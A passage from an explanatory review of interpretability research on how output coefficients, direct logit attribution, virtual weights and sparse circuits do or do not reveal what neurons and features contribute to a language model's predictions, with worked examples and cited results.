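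The vector an early neuron writes may not reach the output in full, although the neuron's coefficient is calculated as if it did. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and found that a vector written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction at the output, while a vector written in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths.

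Oskin also tested whether the unembedding can show which neurons in the middle of the network influence one another. He described what a component writes by the tokens it promotes through the unembedding, and what the next component reads by the reading layer's representation of tokens. The two descriptions did not match (correlation −0.02). When he used the reading layer's representation for both, the correlation was 0.28, and the real connections scored higher than random ones of the same size in 76% of cases. The unembedding had therefore failed to reveal connections that were present.

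### Writes that later layers erase

A component's large direct effect can also overstate its importance. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components might clear information from the residual stream to make room for more. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case among the attention heads of a four-layer transformer. The same problem arises for anything that writes to the residual stream.

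The ratio (a · b) / ‖b‖² measures how much of a vector b remains in the residual stream a. It is 1 if the whole vector is still present and 0 if none of it is. For the output of one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output. When the first head's output was subtracted from what these six heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so they were responding to that output and not writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

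Direct logit attribution counts the first head's write and its removal by the erasing heads as two separate effects. Across the model's top two predictions at each position, the first head's contributions had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what the first head appeared to contribute.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which the attribution is misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But the head's attributed effect stayed the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, which shows that the head wasn't using the prompt. A constant push towards "bottom" would still be an effect if it reached the output, so the claim that the head has no effect depends on the evidence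 of erasure.

Erasure on this scale may be widespread in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and a lowest value of about −0.4. Layers farther apart did not oppose each other on average. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote.

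Directions varied around that average. The next layer removed almost all of what the previous layer had written in some directions and reinforced it in others, so a neuron's output could nearly disappear within one layer or grow. Patrawala and colleagues also showed that the opposition is learned. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. They did not find it in GPT-2 or Phi. Much of the research on output coefficients relies on GPT-2, and its results may therefore overstate how well direct effects persist through later layers in newer models.

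Cancellation also affects how many components seem to matter. Oskin split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from MLP neurons and from the individual channels of attention heads. In the median of 18 models, the contributions against the token added up to seven times the net total, so a net total of 1 would come from about 8 in favour and 7 against. A prediction depended on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when measured against the sum of absolute values, but on dozens when measured against the net total.

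The smaller number doesn't show that the other components could be deleted, so Oskin tested this separately. In his main model, eight components were enough to produce the same token when he set all the others at that position to zero and let the eight respond. Eight randomly chosen components never produced that token in 115 predictions. He left earlier positions in the text intact, so the result applies only to the last stage of the computation.

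### Compensation after an ablation

Erasure and self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a component that a researcher has removed, both make total effects smaller than direct ones. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the two with a simple model in which one component writes u, a later one adds f, and the output is their sum. With erasure, f is always the negative of whatever the first component writes, so the output is zero with or without the first component. With self-repair, f is normally zero but becomes u when the first component is removed, so the output is always u. In both cases the first component has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero, but its contribution reaches the intact model's output only with self-repair.

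Both patterns appeared in the Chinchilla model. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the correct answer, a later attention layer often promoted it more strongly than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the top token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which trains a model to work with parts missing, cannot explain them because this model was trained without it.

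Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads in several models on general text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

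Part of this self-repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which makes the divisor smaller and all the logits larger. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in every case when they set the output to zero. They estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this number a rough indication.

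Another part of this compensation comes from a small number of neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that the few strong neurons are not the only ones involved, and that about 40% of the last layer's neurons change slightly and mostly cancel out.

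These neurons usually contribute negatively to the correct token's logit in the intact model, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that some are the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described. The coefficient correctly shows that such a neuron lowers the token's logit, but not that it does so in response to a particular head and would stop if that head were removed.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

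Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair mostly has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. They also argue that nothing new switches on when a component is removed. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail.

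They first used the unembedding to list neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". In each model, only one or two neurons on the list drove the answer. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron in layer 18 did so, promoting "true" and "yes" and suppressing "false". Others with equally clear token lists did nothing or worked against the correct answer, including one in layer 23 of the same model that suppresses "lie" and "lying". It was impossible to tell from the token lists which neurons had which role.

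Swapping the leading neurons' activations between the two statements of a pair reduced the models' preference for the correct answer by 53–57%. Because a swap reverses a neuron's signal instead of removing it, swapping a neuron that alone determined the answer would reduce the preference by 200%. If the response is linear, the leading neurons' signal therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the preference, about half the share that Ahmad and colleagues attribute to them.

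The researchers then varied the signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no difference between the statements (λ = 0) to full reversal (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much a later direction supported the correct answer. For most directions the result was close to a straight line:

support = constant + γλ.

Of 81 directions that the leading neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A direction with a negative slope opposes the leading neurons in the intact model, and its opposition shrinks as their signal does, which looks like repair after an ablation. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted two intermediate steps fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A direction that became active only after serious damage would not fit a line.

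The weights gave some indication of how strong each connection was. The more closely a leading neuron's output vector matched the later direction's input weights, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This match, a virtual weight between the two components, was a better guide to their interaction than the tokens either one promotes, but it did not predict whether the later direction would help or oppose.

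The evidence comes mainly from one kind of question with a one-word answer, and from directions chosen for their connection to truth and falsehood. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation here, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%. The difference in method could explain the gap, because swapping an activation for its value on a similar sentence should change the length of the residual stream less than removing a whole head's output does.

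Ahmad and colleagues also suggest that earlier measurements of self-repair were so noisy because setting an activation to zero removes different amounts of signal on different inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, and a value of 4 carries no information about the answer. Zero is on the same side of 4 as the false value, but four times as far away. Zeroing the neuron therefore reverses its signal on the true statement and keeps its correct signal on the false one, making the signal four times as strong in both cases. The neuron would look essential on the true statement and harmful on the false one, while setting its activation to 4 would remove the signal from both.

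## A one-layer language model with every virtual weight measured

Later layers and normalisation often explain why a component's direct effect differs from its total effect, but a large weight can be useless even in a network with neither. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic calculated every virtual weight in a small transformer and compared each weight's size with its estimated effect on the model's predictions. They found large weights with no useful effect even on the shortest path from an input token to a logit.

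### The model and its expansion

The transformer has a single layer with four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, and no normalisation or biases. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. About 2.1 million of its 2.9 million parameters are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss on new text is 3.38 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for a model that gives every token the same probability. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 1 in 29 and 1 in 4,096 for the correct next token.

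They then rewrote the model as a list of connections between inputs, features and logits. Features are units that stand in for the neurons. An input is one of the 4,096 tokens or one of the 1,024 positions in the text. Each connection has a virtual weight, the product of the matrices along its path. The connections fall into six families, and the counts for attention cover all four heads.

| Path | Number of virtual weights |
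|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Input to logit, through attention | 84 million |
| Input to feature, through attention | 84 million |
| Input to input (how strongly one position attends to another) | 105 million |

The model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of parameters, so training could not have set each weight separately. For instance, the 21 million weights from inputs to logits are all dot products of 256-dimensional vectors. Changing a token's vector to strengthen one of these weights also changes thousands of others.

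### Features in place of neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. A penalty during training keeps most of the transcoder's units, called features, inactive on any one input, in the hope that each will have a single meaning. This transcoder has 4,096 features, four times the number of neurons in the MLP. It does not reproduce the MLP's output exactly, so the researchers add the difference back at every position without attributing it to any weight.

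The weight from a feature to a logit is calculated with the same formula as a neuron's output coefficient, but features and neurons are different units, so we can't tell from the study how many of the model's neuron coefficients are large but useless. Features usually have clearer meanings than neurons, so we might expect their weights to be easier to interpret. If size is a poor guide to which feature weights are useful, it is probably no better for neuron coefficients, though the study did not test this.

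Like ReLU neurons, features have an arbitrary scale. Rescaling a feature, along with its activation threshold, changes neither the transcoder's output nor the penalty, which multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's output vector. The training objective therefore doesn't determine the size of a feature's weights to the logits.

In larger models, many features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features whose input and output vectors both matched those of a single neuron with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. These "neuron features" were rare in early layers. In late layers, they were still a minority of the features but typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they fired about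 a third as often as the neurons they matched, so a feature's coefficients may describe what its neuron does in only some of the contexts where the neuron fires.

The remaining features varied more between training runs, which suggests that they depend partly on how the transcoder was trained. A transcoder can also produce the right output by a different method from the MLP's, as Olah (2025) discusses in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model with a known mechanism, where transcoders that span several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. The weights from inputs to logits avoid these problems because they don't involve the transcoder.

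### Interference weights

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps create unintended connections. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, and the network only has to copy each feature's value to its own output. The weight from each feature to its own output is 1, as intended, but the weight to each of the other two outputs is −0.5 instead of 0.

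If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two negative errors. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the outputs for the active features are half their true values. These weights cause little error overall if features are rarely active together.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied networks of this kind and considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the network had enough dimensions. The second, which Turner and colleagues adopt, counts a whole weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A weight of 1.5 that should ideally be 2 contains interference of −0.5 under the first definition but is probably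 a useful weight under the second.

In a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were clearly positive in two separately trained copies, while the interference weights were unrelated between the copies. But in an earlier one-layer language model, a feature for base64 text had useful and apparently meaningless weights of similar size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues made the task harder by putting 128 features in 16 dimensions and having the network approximate a sparse set of random connections instead of copying its input. No size cutoff could then separate the useful weights from the interference weights.

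### Effectiveness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities would move if one removed the weight, regardless of whether they would get better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × the average over inputs of Varₚ(a).

Here a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the 4,096 logits on one input, and p lists the model's probabilities for the same tokens. The variance is

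Varₚ(a) = (p₁a₁² + p₂a₂² + …) − (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …)².

This variance measures how unevenly the weight changes the logits, counting each token in proportion to its probability. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit therefore has a variance of zero. For small changes, half the variance is close to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The variance is taken over tokens on a single input, unlike the variance of a neuron's activation, which is taken over inputs.

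The formula becomes simpler for a weight w that leads to a single logit j. If the source has activation s, then a has one non-zero entry, sw. The variance is pⱼ(sw)² − pⱼ²(sw)², and so

effectiveness = ½ w² × the average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

When the source is a token, s is 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise. The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is largest when token j has 50% probability, and close to zero when j is almost certain or almost impossible. A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active, or if its target is never a plausible next token when the source is active.

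Suppose an input token has a weight of 3 to a word with a probability of one in a million, and a weight of 1 to a word with a probability of 20%. Each time the token occurs, half the variance is 0.0000045 for the first weight and 0.08 for the second, so the smaller weight is almost 18,000 times as effective.

### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the weight improves the model's predictions on average and negative if it makes them worse. For a weight that leads to a single logit, removing it changes the loss at one position by

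log[1 − pⱼ(1 − exp(−sw))], plus sw if token j actually comes next.

If sw = 1 and pⱼ = 20%, the logarithm is −0.135. Removing the weight then lowers the loss by 0.135 when another token comes next and raises it by 0.865 when j does. The weight is therefore helpful on average if j comes next more than 13.5% of the time. If j comes next 20% of the time, the weight does harm at four positions out of five, but its helpfulness is still 0.065.

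Most weights help at some positions and hurt at others, so determining the sign of a weight's average effect takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation for weights that don't lead directly to logits, so for the model as a whole they measured it only on random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

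### The largest weight from "IN"

The training text includes some academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, predicting "E" after the token "IN". The direct path from the input adds most to " Mrs", attention adds most to "ely", and the MLP adds most to "ATION", but "E" has the highest total because all three paths raise it fairly strongly. For example, if each path added 6 to its own top token and 4 to "E", "E" would have a total of 12.

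The largest weight from "IN" to any logit raises the logit of "utions", the end of words such as "solutions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so by the formula above, the weight can only increase the loss. The increase is small because the other paths lower the logit of "utions" enough to keep its probability very small. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

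When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second. The other top tokens were also plausible continuations in capitals.

Superposition is the likely explanation for the large weight in this example, since making it large would not have helped the model if training could have set each virtual weight separately. The arbitrary scale of activations plays no part, because the source is a token that is either present or absent. Later layers, normalisation and transcoder errors play no part either.

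However, large weights are often meaningful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights are to the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights include those to " European" and " fran". The largest weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top because effectiveness does not depend on whether the change it measures is an improvement.

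Large weights can also cancel. One feature fires on new lines in computer code, and its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Positions also reach the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two together add a roughly constant amount. The feature therefore depends little on position, although its largest weights seem to suggest that it detects it. The most useful weights are the negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which stop the feature from firing on them, and the small weight from the newline token.

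### No gap at which to cut

The weights from "IN" to the logits are roughly normally distributed, and the median weight is about a third the size of the largest. For 4,096 Gaussian values centred at zero, the median would be about 18% of the largest, so by this measure the weights look less sparse than Gaussian noise.

Effectiveness is distributed very differently from size. It spans ten orders of magnitude, and the median weight from "IN" is 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one. Differences in size explain little of this, because even after the formula squares the weight, a weight of median size loses only a factor of about nine compared with the largest. Most of the spread must come from how plausible the target tokens are. Even on this scale, effectiveness declines continuously, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights, so any cutoff is a matter of choice.

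The researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the whole model, chosen to include many of the most effective ones. Ineffective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Sorting by size produced no such consistent gap.

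### Pruning virtual weights

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Ordinary pruning removes a model's parameters instead, so it is a less direct test of whether importance can be read from coefficients.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.01 nats in loss means the probability of the correct token falls by about 1%, and an increase of 0.07 means it falls by about 7%. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights remained, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level of pruning.

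Effectiveness also did far better than size within each family, except among the negative weights from features to logits. The feature-to-logit family is the closest to neuron coefficients, and its negative weights resemble those of suppression neurons. Turner and colleagues plot the results for these negative weights in an appendix but do not explain the exception.

One possible reason is that the effectiveness formula uses the target's probability with the weight still in place. Suppose a feature lowers a token's logit by 8 and the token has a probability of 0.01%. The formula gives ½ × 64 × 0.0001 = 0.0032. Without the weight, the token's probability would rise to 23%, so the true KL divergence is 0.26, about 80 times the estimate. The formula therefore underrates weights that strongly suppress their targets. Negative weights from input tokens were not an exception even though the same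 error affects them, but feature activations can be larger than 1, which would make the error worse for features. If this explanation is right, it would be better to rank suppressing weights by the exact change in probabilities than by the formula.

### Why the model is still dense

Removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. To find out how many weights one would have to keep, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of a random sample of 7,765. Of these, 47.6% helped on average and about 13% had no effect. Random error would give about half of a set of useless weights a positive average, so the 47.6% is weak evidence by itself. But tens of percent were still helpful when the researchers counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. That amounts to tens of millions of helpful weights in the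 whole model.

Most of these weights help very little. The researchers added up the positive helpfulness scores in the sample and found that the top 2.43% of all sampled weights, about 189 weights, accounted for 90% of the total. The other 3,500 or so helpful weights accounted for the remaining 10%, so a weight in the top group helped, on average, about 170 times as much as a helpful weight outside it. The top 13.6% of the sample accounted for 99% of the total.

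Whether the model is sparse therefore depends on how much extra loss is acceptable. The model's predictions are 4.94 nats better than uniform guessing. If the weights' effects were additive, giving up a tenth of their help would raise the loss by about half a nat, far more than the 0.07-nat increase from removing 85% of the weights. The effects are not additive, so this is only a rough guide. Even 2.43% of the virtual weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of original parameters.

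The harmful weights are numerous but weak. Their scores in the sample add up to only about 8% of the total for the helpful ones, so removing them would not improve the model much. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would produce a much sparser model either. They think a better basis is more promising, for example one that groups tokens by language or part of speech. Changing the basis did make the networks that add modulo 113 much sparser, but there the task suggested which basis to use.

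### Features in larger models

Measuring every virtual weight in this way is impractical in a large model. Adjusting virtual weights for how often the features they connect are active together takes less computation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) applied this approach to groups of features that look alike. In one example, two features both fired on text about green, and their top output tokens were mostly words for green. When a model answered a question about the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature mainly connected to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the question asked for green's code, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

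The researchers assembled ten such groups, each with three to five features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5. Given examples of text that activated each feature, the model scored 0.457. Adding the top output tokens helped little, improving the score to 0.446, while adding the adjusted connections to later features instead improved it to 0.381. The test was small, and it was difficult because the researchers chose groups whose features look alike.

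### Training with mostly zero weights

One can train a model to have few nonzero weights instead of searching a dense model for the useful ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this by setting all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Selecting weights by size is less risky here than in a finished model, because the remaining weights can adapt during training. By contrast, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing the smallest weights from a trained vision transformer made its circuits larger.

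An output coefficient is easier to interpret in such a model. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, each neuron writes to five of them at random, and each token's unembedding vector reads from five at random. About 97.5% of neuron-token pairs then share no dimension, so their coefficients are exactly zero. Unlike a small coefficient, a zero does not depend on the neuron's arbitrary scale.

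Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target while all other parts of the model were fixed at their average activations. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons and one attention head. These parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

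At a fixed model size, sparser weights reduced general ability. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. But the circuits often worked differently from the models that contained them.

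One task was to continue sentences such as "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he". About ten nodes (neurons and other single entries in the model's vectors) were enough for high accuracy. Drori then made the task nonsensical by changing the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male names. The search still found a circuit of only about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model performs the task in that way, or at all.

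Some nodes also functioned differently when the rest of the model was removed. In one circuit, a node in an MLP's output distinguished questions from statements and, depending on its activation, lowered the question mark's logit. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

Another task used sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the search examples, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model chose correctly 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on that shortcut. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the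 shortcut and almost always failed when the genders matched.

The final normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing most nodes shrinks the divisor, so a few nodes can produce a large logit difference that depends on many nodes in the full model. When Drori held the divisor at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding it fixed made circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation is not the only cause.

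Drori blames the search for circuits rather than weight-sparse training. He set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, and he suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. Turner and colleagues avoid part of the problem by scoring each weight while the rest of the model is intact, so a weight cannot score highly for a function it acquires only after pruning. Their scores do not measure the effect of removing many weights together.

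A commenter on Drori's post proposed a stricter test for circuits. The circuit's nodes stay active, and an optimiser chooses which of the other nodes to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only because the errors from its missing nodes happen to cancel would fail this test.

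## Subject-verb agreement: small sets of neurons found by attribution and ablation

The weights of an ordinary pretrained model are dense, but a small set of its neurons can still account for most of a behaviour. The strongest evidence comes from subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", because the verb agrees with "keys" and not with "cabinet". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons out of millions of candidates account for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Researchers found these neurons by estimating each candidate's effect on the output, including its effect through later layers, and checked the result by ablating all the others. They would have missed many of the 200 if they had used only a list of output coefficients.

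### Faithfulness and completeness

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses four sentence templates from an existing benchmark. The simplest has only a subject, such as "The parents". Another adds a phrase with a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", and the other two contain relative clauses, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Each sentence has a partner in which the noun that controls the verb is singular instead of plural, or the reverse. For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs to select neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. Their measure is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the form that would be correct in the partner sentence.

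The researchers count a neuron at each position in the text as a separate candidate. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so a five-word prompt has about 2.3 million candidates. They score all of them, keep the top k as the circuit, and replace every other neuron's activation with its average over the dataset. Attention heads are not candidates in this test, so they are not ablated.

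Let m(M) be the average logit difference of the intact model, m(∅) the difference with every candidate ablated, and m(C) the difference when only the circuit's neurons keep their own activations. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Completeness is the same formula applied after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating the circuit leaves 0.85, its completeness is 0.1. High faithfulness means the circuit is sufficient, and low completeness means it is necessary. Only sufficiency was tested for the four neurons in Casper's toy transformer.

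### Activation times gradient

Ablating 2.3 million candidates one at a time would take too long, so Arora and colleagues estimate each neuron's importance from gradients. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the difference changes as that activation changes. Because this rate can be erratic in a deep network, they use relevance patching (RelP), which calculates it in a simplified, nearly linear copy of the model.

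For a given input, RelP freezes the divisor in every normalisation step, the pattern of every attention head, and the sigmoid factor in every gated neuron (Swish multiplies the gate value by a sigmoid of itself). The output on that input stays the same, but gradients no longer flow through the frozen parts. Each gated neuron still multiplies two values that depend on the input, which would count its effect twice. If the values are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but each value times its gradient is also 6, so the two scores add up to 12. RelP halves the gradient at these products so that the scores in each layer add up to the right total.

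With paired sentences, a neuron's score is

(activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × gradient,

averaged over the pairs. For a neuron in the last layer, at the last position, only the output matrix, the final normalisation and the unembedding remain between the activation and the logits. With the divisor s frozen, the gradient is cᵢ/s, where cᵢ is the neuron's output coefficient for the two verbs. The activation times the gradient is then aᵢcᵢ/s, which is exactly the neuron's contribution under direct logit attribution. The paired score is the change in that contribution between the two sentences.

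For neurons in earlier layers, the gradient also includes every path through later neurons and through the values that attention heads move. For neurons at earlier positions, the gradient doesn't include the coefficient, because the model calculates the verb's logits from the residual stream at the last word. A neuron acting at "keys" has no direct effect on the verb, however large its coefficients are, and can affect it only if an attention head carries its output forward.

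The main alternative, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original one, without simplifying the model. It averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies by the total change. In the earlier example of an early neuron that acts through a later one, the later neuron computes ReLU(2a − 1) from the early neuron's activation a and has a coefficient of 3. When a goes from 0 to 1, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 6 for the second. The average is 3, which is the early neuron's true total effect. RelP uses only the gradient at the end point and gives 6.

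Integrated gradients is thus the more accurate method in this small case. But in a large model it needs several passes (ten in this study, against one for RelP), and its estimates are noisy. Even exact effects for single neurons might not identify the best set, because the effects interact. The scores are therefore only a way to find candidates, and a circuit still has to be tested by ablation in the original model.

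### About 200 neurons in Llama

With RelP and paired sentences, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness using about 200 neurons, averaged over the four templates. That is less than 0.01% of the candidates in a five-word prompt. With integrated gradients, the neurons did somewhat worse than features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list with few active entries), but RelP closed this gap.

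Earlier circuit studies had concluded that neurons were a poor basis partly because the studies used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the activations inside the layer. In Llama, circuits made from those entries had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from the activations. A single neuron generally writes to all 4,096 entries of the output vector, so keeping one neuron's effect means keeping many entries. The ratio was about the same in Gemma 2 2B, and neuron circuits were also much smaller in Gemma 2 9B.

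The scores of neurons are also spread fairly evenly over the model's depth, while the scores of the output entries concentrate in the last two layers. In a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 4140 in layer 17, which fires on plural nouns in several languages, has one of the highest scores at the subject. Its coefficients relate only to which token might follow "secretaries", so they can't explain the choice between "have" and "has" after "cars". Neuron 12056 in layer 19 has a high score at the subject, the preposition and the final noun, so it appears in the circuit three times.

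The connections between these neurons are much less sparse. When the researchers pruned the connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they needed to keep about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness. They also say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Some neurons have a large effect on their own. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, for example, responds to phrases about state capitals. In a further study of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers scaled this neuron's activation. For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

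### With and without paired sentences

Partner sentences are easy to write for agreement but not for most behaviours, so Arora and colleagues also scored neurons from the original sentences alone, multiplying the whole activation by the gradient. Circuits made of neurons were still much smaller than the alternatives, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. But the researchers were again measuring the logit difference between two forms of one verb, so they had to know which contrast to look for.

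In a balanced set of sentences, a neuron that fires equally on singular and plural subjects gets unpaired scores that largely cancel out. Suppose raising a neuron's activation by 1 always favours the plural verb by g, and the neuron's activation is p on plural subjects and q on singular ones. Its unpaired score is pg on a plural sentence and −qg on a singular one, since the correct verb is now the singular. The average is (p − q)g/2, half the paired score, so both methods rank neurons in the same order. In an unbalanced set, the scores of neurons that fire equally on both would not cancel out in this way, so unpaired scores could favour them.

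### How the circuit shrinks during training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia models, whose intermediate versions are public. They studied pythia-1b and ten copies of pythia-410m trained from different random starting points, using sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors".

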